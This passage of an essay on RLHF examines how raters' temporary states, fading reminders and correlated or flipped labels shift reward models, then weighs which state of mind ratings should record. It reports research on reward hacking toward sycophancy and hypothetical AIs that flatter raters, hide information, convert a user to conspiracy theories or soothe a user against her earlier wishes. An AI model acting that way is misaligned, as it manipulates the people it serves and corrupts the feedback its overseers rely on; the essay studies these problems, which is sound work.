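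The reward model's input doesn't include s, so the model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the raters' states. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as the day of the week when a rater's preferences depend on it. The paper proves that, with enough data, the reward model ranks replies by how often each would win against the others, averaged over the hidden context. The ranking therefore doesn't reflect how strongly raters feel. Suppose raters mildly prefer a padded reply in 60% of sessions and strongly prefer a short one in the 40% that begin with a reminder. If they always pick the reply they prefer, the padded one gets the higher score.

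The second step is to calculate the average shift. If a state changes the probability of choosing A by δ, and a fraction f of the labels come from raters in that state, the average probability moves from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. For example, if 20% of labels come from strained raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting reply, the average rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift.

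The third step converts the shift into a change in the reward model's scores. If the model fits the average exactly, the difference between the scores of A and B changes by

Δr = ln[(p₀ + fδ) / (1 − p₀ − fδ)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

A move from 0.50 to 0.53 gives a Δr of about 0.12. A real reward model fits many pairs at once, so it would only approximate this.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to get high scores, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from its starting point. If this training reaches its optimum, the odds of the model writing A instead of B are exp(Δr/λ) times what they would have been without the shift. If the model would otherwise have written the two replies equally often, a λ of 1 makes it write A 53% of the time, which matches the raters. A λ of 0.5 raises this to 56%, so a weak penalty can exaggerate a small shift in the labels.

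This formula compares only two replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes a whole type of reply more common. This happens when replies of that type tend to score higher among the replies the starting model would write, with extra weight on very high scores. The researchers tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

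That result supports the last step of the argument, from scores to replies, but does not show that a passing state caused the difference in scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the earlier steps as a hypothesis and chose illustrative values for f and δ rather than measuring them.

### An effect that halves every hour

To see how fading changes these numbers, suppose raters choose the shorter of two replies with probability 0.50, and a reminder about padding raises this to 0.60. They then work at a steady pace for four hours, and we assume the effect halves every hour.

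Averaged over the session, the effect is (1 − 2⁻⁴) / (4 ln 2), or about 34%, of its original size, so the average shift is about 0.034 instead of 0.10. The table gives the consequences with λ = 0.5, along with three other cases.

| Effect of the reminder | Average shift | Change in score difference | Odds of the shorter reply multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 10 minutes | 0.006 | 0.024 | 1.05 |
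| Halves every hour | 0.034 | 0.135 | 1.31 |
| Halves every hour, but the reminder returns hourly | 0.072 | 0.290 | 1.79 |
| Does not fade | 0.100 | 0.405 | 2.25 |

A language model that would otherwise have written the two replies equally often now writes the shorter one 57% of the time in the second case and 69% in the last. By the end of the session the raters have almost returned to their old habits, but the model keeps about a third of the shift in preference for as long as the developer uses it. Here, a half-life of ten minutes would make the change negligible and one of several hours would make it noticeable, but the experiments on implicit bias could not distinguish between them.

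The model receives a third of the reminder's effect, whether the reminder corrected raters who overvalued padding or made them reject useful detail. A third of the correction is still better than none. Fading reduces both the correction and the mistake, so it doesn't by itself make a model generalise badly.

If the prompts come in a fixed order, fading can make the reward model generalise wrongly. Suppose the raters judge medical replies in the first hour and travel advice in the last. The average shift is 0.072 for the medical replies and only 0.009 for the travel advice. The reward model isn't given the time of each rating, so it may learn that brevity matters in medicine but hardly in travel, and apply that difference to new prompts. Shuffling the prompts prevents this, although it doesn't restore the part of the effect that faded.

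### Raters who share conditions

Raters who work at the same site may be tired or upset at the same time. Their labels then contain less independent information than the number of raters suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with the design effect, a standard correction from survey research:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the judgments of two raters in the same group. With 200 raters per group and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9. If each rater gives one label, 1,000 raters at five sites provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Hiring more people at those sites would barely help, because no site can provide more information than 1/ρ, or 10, independent raters.

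The correlation makes the average shift harder to detect but doesn't change its size. With 1,000 independent raters, a preference close to 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 48, the margin is about 14 points, too wide to detect a 3-point shift. The value of 0.1 is also illustrative, since no one has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

A test set labeled by the same raters would not reveal the problem either. If strain shifts the training and test labels equally, the reward model will predict the test labels well because it has learned the shift.

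### Predictions that would test the hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. They derive five predictions:

- The longer raters have worked with distressing content, the more they should prefer such replies.
- Models trained on their ratings should be especially comforting when users are distressed or lonely, and ordinary on neutral questions.
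- Models trained with different groups of raters, working under different conditions, should differ most on distressing prompts.
- On those prompts, affected models should spend more of the reply on validating the user's feelings and less on advice or sources of help.
- When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models should lean toward support.

Only the first prediction is directly about raters. Testing it requires companies' private records, and the results would need careful interpretation because raters with long exposure may also receive different tasks. The other four predictions are about models' replies, which could also be comforting because the developer wanted them to be.

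A planned pilot study would examine three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, saved at successive stages of training. It would test whether the researchers' measures of comforting language work, but not whether raters' states affect models. Another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for this training, so the pilot might detect a bias that passed from GPT-4o to Tulu 3 without involving a human rater.

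A developer could test an ordinary session-level intervention more directly by randomly assigning raters to a reminder or no reminder and giving both groups the same shuffled pairs. The developer would then train separate reward models on each group's first-hour and last-hour labels. If the two groups' models differ for the first hour but not for the last, the reminder's effect reached the reward model but had faded from the labels by the last hour. The developer would need several training runs per group to rule out chance differences between models.

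### What random errors do

States that vary in no particular direction act more like random errors. *Aligning to Illusions*, the paper in which raters overlooked most swaps of their choices, also tests how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a randomly chosen share of them, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result.

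The reward margin (the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies) halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy on new pairs hardly changed when few labels were swapped. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The reason is that random swaps weaken a preference without reversing it. If a share p of raters prefer A, and a share s of the labels get swapped, the share of labels favouring A becomes

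0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

If raters prefer reply A to reply B 75% of the time, swapping 20% of their labels at random lowers that rate to 65%. The ideal difference between the reward model's scores for the two replies falls from 1.10 to 0.62, but A still scores higher. Accuracy measures only which reply scores higher, so a developer who checks nothing else could miss the narrower gap.

The damage still matters when the developer uses the scores. Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. The picks got worse as the share of swapped labels rose. At 50%, when the labels carried no information, the picks were no better than random. But that reward model, which had come to rank replies partly by length, still gave its picks higher scores as it chose from more replies.

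These thresholds are a rough guide, because the 16% and 33% are in addition to errors already in the original labels, and because commercial reward models are usually larger. The larger model's greater tolerance may also come from its different design.

In another test, Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls or the 30% with the clearest winners. Swapping the close calls reversed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear cases and 20% for a random 30%. Random swaps still leave seven right labels for every three wrong ones among the close calls, whereas this targeted swap made every close call's label wrong.

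A passing state should also affect close calls most. A push that moves a 50% preference to 60% moves a 95% preference only to about 97%. But no ordinary reminder would reverse every close call, so Wu's test is an extreme version of what a state might do.

### What a push in one direction does

A shift in one direction can reverse a preference that random errors would leave intact. Suppose 52% of raters ordinarily prefer a padded reply to a short one. Swapping 20% of the labels at random reduces this to 51.2%, so the padded reply still wins. The fading reminder in the earlier example would reduce it to about 48.6%, so the short reply would win. Collecting more labels would make the reward model more likely to learn the raters' ordinary preference in the first case, but more likely to learn the reversed preference in the second.

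Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained a language model on a version of the same Anthropic data, flipping labels either at random or to favour shorter replies. The table gives accuracy on test pairs for three training methods. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO built to resist noise. GAPO, the researchers' own method, gives less weight to pairs whose preference weakens most after a slight change to the model.

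| Method | No flips | 10% random | 10% by length | 20% random | 20% by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 65.6% | 63.3% | 64.9% | 58.3% |

With DPO, flipping 10% of labels at random lowered the score by 1 point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by almost 12 and left the model close to chance. The figures are somewhat noisy, since DPO did better with 20% flipped by length than with 10%, but length-based flips did more harm than random ones in every comparison.

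This is the best support here for premise 4, because a modest push in one direction made predictions on new pairs less accurate. It doesn't test fading, though, because the flips in the dataset were permanent. The test also treated the original labels as correct, so a developer who thinks the original raters overvalued length might want this kind of change and would count some of the lost accuracy as an improvement.

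### Technical responses and what they assume

Developers can try to correct for unstable labels during training or when they collect the ratings. Each method assumes something about why the labels vary.

Noise-robust training mostly assumes that errors are random. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of being flipped, and adjusts the training so that the errors cancel out on average. If a share q of the labels favour response A, the method in effect treats the true share as (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). With an ε of 0.1, it would correct 60% to 62.5%.

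That correction is right for random flips, but it amplifies a push in one direction. In the fading example, the reminder moved the average preference from 50% to 53.4%, and the method would then estimate the true preference at 54.2%.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the chance of a flipped label for each pair from features such as the average length of the two replies and the size of the difference between them. This suits raters who make more mistakes on long or difficult pairs. But the features ignore which reply the rater chose, so the method cannot represent a reminder that changes labels only when the rater would otherwise have chosen the longer reply. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) still describes errors that depend on the item as an open challenge for reward models.

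**Weighting recent labels** assumes that the newest preferences are the right ones. In *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), Son, Bankes and colleagues multiply each label's weight by a constant, such as 0.95, for every time step since it was collected, so a label about 14 steps older than the newest counts half as much. They simulated opinions moving gradually from typical American answers to those of another country. Their method predicted the final opinions with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. The method requires a date for each label, and its theoretical guarantee holds only if there is a known limit on how much preferences can change.

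Giving more weight to a rater's later labels is reasonable when people change their minds for good, which may partly explain why prediction errors grew over time for the least stable people in the study by Keswani and colleagues. It makes less sense for moods, because a rater's mood on Friday is no more authoritative than their mood on Monday. If the effect of a reminder fades during a session, this weighting favours the labels given when the effect has nearly gone. That helps a developer who wants raters' ordinary judgments and hurts one who wants the judgments they make after the reminder.

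Recording the session and time of each rating captures part of the hidden context. A developer could then fit a reward model with an extra term for padding that depends on the hours since the reminder. When scoring new replies, they could set that term to its value just after the reminder, or remove it to predict ordinary judgments. The developer would need some sessions without a reminder, because raters also get tired as the hours pass, and a roughly correct description of how the reminder's effect fades. Giving the model only the date may not be enough. When Son and colleagues added the time step to each prompt, predictions did not meaningfully improve.

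If nobody recorded the conditions, a developer can still look for signs that they mattered. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to give each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data influenced the raters. In a test, the method detected that a dataset mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness. It could not distinguish the effects of tiredness from lasting disagreement between raters. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that such methods also ignore that many labels come from the same rater. A record of who gave each label, and in which session, would let developers look for shifts that affect all the labels from a session.

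Spreading an item's ratings over several sessions averages out a rater's passing states only if those states vary around the rater's ordinary condition. It cannot remove an influence that is present in every session, such as a reminder beforehand. Many preference datasets have only one rating per pair, so a developer may have to spread similar pairs over different sessions instead.

Repeating the intervention assumes that the developer wants its effect and that the effect returns at full strength each time. In the fading example, an hourly reminder raises the average shift from 0.034 to 0.072. Showing the reminder with every pair could keep the shift at 0.10, unless raters stop noticing it. A developer can check for this by comparing reminded and unreminded raters on the same pairs in the first and last weeks of a contract.

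## Which state of mind the ratings should record

Premise 3 of the durability argument is that a judgment made in a temporary state of mind does not express what the rater values. Retests alone cannot settle whether this is true, because when a person's judgments conflict, someone still has to decide which should count.

Suppose a user who speaks African American English asks a chatbot to draft a message to an old friend. The draft opens with a word that friends use as a greeting in that dialect, but a rater takes it as an insult and marks the draft offensive. The rater then reads a reminder about dialect and withdraws the judgment. The next day, without the reminder, the rater marks the same draft offensive again.

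### Why the rater changed back

Keswani and colleagues distinguish "legitimate" changes in a moral preference, such as those that come from reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness, wandering attention or bias. They argue that an AI should follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones. At least three stories fit the rater's behaviour:

- The rater forgot what the word means. Withdrawing the judgment was legitimate, and returning to it was a lapse.
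- The rater remembered, thought about it overnight and decided that a chatbot shouldn't use the word even as a greeting. Returning to the judgment was legitimate.
- The rater never accepted the reminder and withdrew the judgment only to avoid seeming prejudiced. The withdrawal was arbitrary.

All three stories produce the same labels: offensive, not offensive, offensive. The labels alone therefore can't show which story is true. Keswani and colleagues had the same problem with their kidney data, because even several sessions of choices rarely showed why a particular person had changed. They call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and recommend collecting people's reasons too. Which technical remedy is suitable also depends on why the person changed.

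In this case, the developer could ask the rater on the second day what the word means. This question has a right answer, so the developer would not have to rely on the rater explaining their choices, which people often do badly.

### Ordinary judgment

One position is that only ordinary, unprompted judgments should count, because users will read the AI's replies without a reminder beside them. If raters enjoy a leisurely style only after reading an essay on the pleasures of good prose, a model trained on their ratings will irritate users in a hurry. Defenders of this position also think developers have no right to decide what raters should have in mind. On this view the draft is offensive, because the rater called it offensive both times they judged it unprompted.

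The argument about users works well for style but badly for the draft. The user who asked for the draft and the friend both know what the word means, so the reminder brings the rater closer to the ordinary state of the people who will read the message.

A state of mind that nobody has influenced is also hard to find. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) concludes from research on constructed preferences that asking for a preference is itself an intervention. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the odds are identical. The AI can influence raters too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) warns that RLHF may lead a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A developer who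 avoids reminders adds no influence but leaves these other influences in place.

Relying on ordinary judgments can also preserve mistakes. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. If raters misread a dialect, a chatbot trained on their ratings might avoid that dialect, and other users would have fewer chances to learn how its speakers use it.

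### Judgment under good conditions

Another position is that people's judgments count only when made under good conditions, however briefly those conditions last. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) proposed testing ethical principles against "considered judgments". Among other things, the person judging must have looked carefully into the facts, have nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, and feel certain of it. By 1971, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls had simplified these conditions to having the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly, which people may lack if they are scared or upset.

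Nothing in the simpler list has to last. A magistrate who has just read a case file can decide the case better than they could a month later, after forgetting the details.

Rawls's 1951 requirement that considered judgments be stable applies only to competent judges, who must know the facts of the case, so it may not support the durability argument. It rules out cases that such judges decide one way one day and another way the next. The rater seems to have changed their judgment in this way, but if they had forgotten what the word means, the second day's judgment doesn't qualify and so cannot make the informed judgment unstable. Stability depends on whether this rater and others withdraw the judgment whenever they have the facts in mind, which requires repeatability rather than persistence.

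The 1951 conditions also help to separate good reminders from bad ones. A rater who withdraws a judgment for fear of seeming prejudiced fails the condition that judges be free of personal consequences for their judgments. Rawls also excluded judgments reached by consciously applying an ethical principle, since using them to test that principle would be circular. A reminder that explains the word gives raters a fact, but if it included a rule never to penalise dialect, their ratings would mostly record whether they followed that rule.

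Some accounts go further and ask what a person would want if they were fully informed and free of bias. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Nobody can collect ratings from a person in that state, and Carroll and colleagues note that people may never reach the states they aspire to. Kanwal and Tran propose, more modestly, that an AI should not add to the factual errors that shape people's preferences and may correct those errors where the evidence is reliable. They apply this only to facts, not to moral disagreements. In their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken beliefs changed what the students wanted from their education.

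The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly and still be confidently wrong. Critics of Rawls's suggestion to discard hesitant judgments include Joseph Raz and Carl Knight. Knight worries that it could make distortions worse. Someone with far-right views who feels an uncertain pull toward equality would lose the judgments that might have corrected those views. Similarly, if the rater is sure that the word is an insult and only hesitantly accepts the reminder, a test of confidence would discard the correction and leave the mistake in place.

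*Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that philosophers can use the method to reach reasonable commitments without first applying a strong filter to their judgments. This defence is less convincing for RLHF. A philosopher can revise a bad initial judgment on reflection, but a reward model is trained on people's labels without a step in which anyone reconsiders them. The conditions under which people rate therefore matter more than the conditions under which philosophers make their initial judgments.

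### Keeping the variation

A third position is that no state of mind should have special authority, so developers should collect ratings in many states and keep the differences between them. If the rater formed a new preference each time, the two verdicts are samples from the same mind, and neither is the true one. The philosopher David Lewis thought that a theory must fit "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". For this rater, that includes the next day's verdict.

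If the developer keeps both verdicts and records which one the rater gave after reading the reminder, a model could learn that the word offends readers who don't know the dialect. It might then use the word in a message to the friend and avoid it in a letter to a stranger.

But not all variation should be kept. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They distinguish this from non-attitudes and from differences caused only by surface wording or the order of the options.

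Averaging ratings made in different states of mind also requires someone to choose the mix. In the experiment by Sap et al., knowing the dialect lowered the share of ratings that marked a tweet as potentially offensive from 42.5% to 33.1%. An even mix of informed and uninformed raters would give 37.8%, and a mix with only a tenth informed would give 41.6%. A developer can postpone this choice by storing the ratings separately, but the AI eventually has to write one reply. Averaging also lets ratings based on a factual mistake influence the result.

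*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values and not the target itself. A developer can therefore choose between states of mind by asking which judgment is better evidence of the rater's values. If the rater forgot what the word means, they probably disapproved of insults and had nothing against friendly greetings on both days, and only their belief about the word changed. The judgment that faded expressed their lasting values better than the one that returned, so premise 3 is false in this story.

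Premise 3 is true if the rater withdrew the judgment only to look good. If they thought it over and rejected the reminder, the later judgment is again the better guide. So why a judgment faded matters more than whether it did. Developers have good reason to tell raters relevant facts, to leave them alone on matters of taste, and to keep both judgments when a rater who knows the facts is still torn between two things they care about.

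### When an AI can change what people want

Carroll and colleagues study a similar problem with users. In their model, a person's reward function, which scores what the AI does, depends on the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state.

For example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who does. Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. After three exposures the total is 100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will convert him. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by both the original Bob's standards and the converted Bob's. They add that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.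 Neither the scores nor a rater's choices are therefore enough to establish whether a change is legitimate.

They compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. Four of these roughly match ways of choosing a rater's state.

| Whose evaluation counts | Counterpart for ratings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person as they would have been without the AI | Ordinary judgment | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
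| The person in one chosen state | Judgment under good conditions | Someone has to choose the state |
| Every state the person could be in, with none worse off than if the AI did nothing | Agreement between all states | May allow the AI to do nothing at all |
| The person at the end | Later endorsement | Rewards the AI for producing a person who approves |

Carroll and colleagues found that all eight either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Under the rule that a rater must agree in every state of mind, the chatbot in the example could not use the greeting, because the uninformed rater objects. This cautious outcome still affects the user, who gets a stiffer message than they asked for.

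Kanwal and Tran agree that this rule would often lead to inaction. They would instead let an AI influence people within limits, including a cap on how far and how fast people's preferences may move from where they would otherwise have been, and a requirement that people approve of the outcome when they judge it from their final state. They don't specify the size of the limits, and they acknowledge that the limits are normative choices. They also admit that comparing people's preferences with what they would have been without intervention is a poor guide when existing preferences reflect discrimination, as the preferences of raters who misread a dialect could.

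### Could developers pick whichever state suits them?

A company that wants a more soothing chatbot could ask raters to recall a lonely evening before they start, and a company that wants shorter, cheaper replies could remind them how busy they are. Either could claim to be creating good conditions for judgment.

Researchers already choose interventions for their effect on the answers, though for better reasons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues noted that other phrasings of their questions might influence people more successfully. But unlike researchers who collect ratings of tact or kindness, they could check the results in their game, where one of the new questions produced a near-perfect agent more often than the original question did.

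But this objection applies to all three positions. A developer who wants ordinary judgments still chooses the raters, the instructions and the working hours, and one who keeps all the variation chooses how often each state appears. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that an AI "aligned to aggregate preference" in fact follows whichever preferences the developer happened to sample with its budget. It adds that explicit principles can be easier to challenge than the hidden norms in RLHF. That is a good reason for developers to disclose which state they choose, but it doesn't help them choose one.

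Rawls faced a similar problem and defined competent judges by traits such as knowledge and open-mindedness, never by their verdicts. Developers could do the same by writing down the conditions they want, and why, before they collect any ratings. The reasons should make sense to someone who doesn't know which ratings the developer hopes for. Requiring raters to understand the dialect they are judging passes this test, but requiring them to feel lonely would need a special justification, such as a chatbot built for lonely people. Publishing the reminder, along with some ratings collected without it, would let outsiders see how much difference it made.

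### Whether later endorsement is enough

Developers might also answer the objection by asking raters later whether they stand by their judgments, but raters must answer this question in some state of mind too. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her eventual satisfaction, so the assistant learns to soothe her worries about her health instead of refusing. Alice ends up content and approves of what it did, although her earlier self would have been horrified. Bob would also approve once converted, so updating the AI with his latest preferences would not undo the change.

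In one respect, raters are better placed than Alice or Bob to judge an intervention if its effect fades. If a rater approves of a reminder after it has stopped influencing them, their approval is fairly independent evidence in its favour, whereas an intervention with a lasting effect could itself cause the rater to approve of it.

Endorsement works less well when the intervention supplies a fact. If the developer asks the next day whether the rater stands by their decision to withdraw the judgment, a rater who has forgotten what the word means will answer based on the same mistake. Explaining the word again would repeat the intervention. But the developer doesn't need the rater's endorsement to find out whether the word is a greeting, because people who speak the dialect can confirm it.

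Asking raters to recall a lonely evening gives them no fact to check, so their later opinion of their ratings matters more. The developer can also describe the request to them on an ordinary day without necessarily bringing back the mood. If most raters know what the developer did and reject their earlier ratings on several ordinary days, the developer should not train on those ratings.
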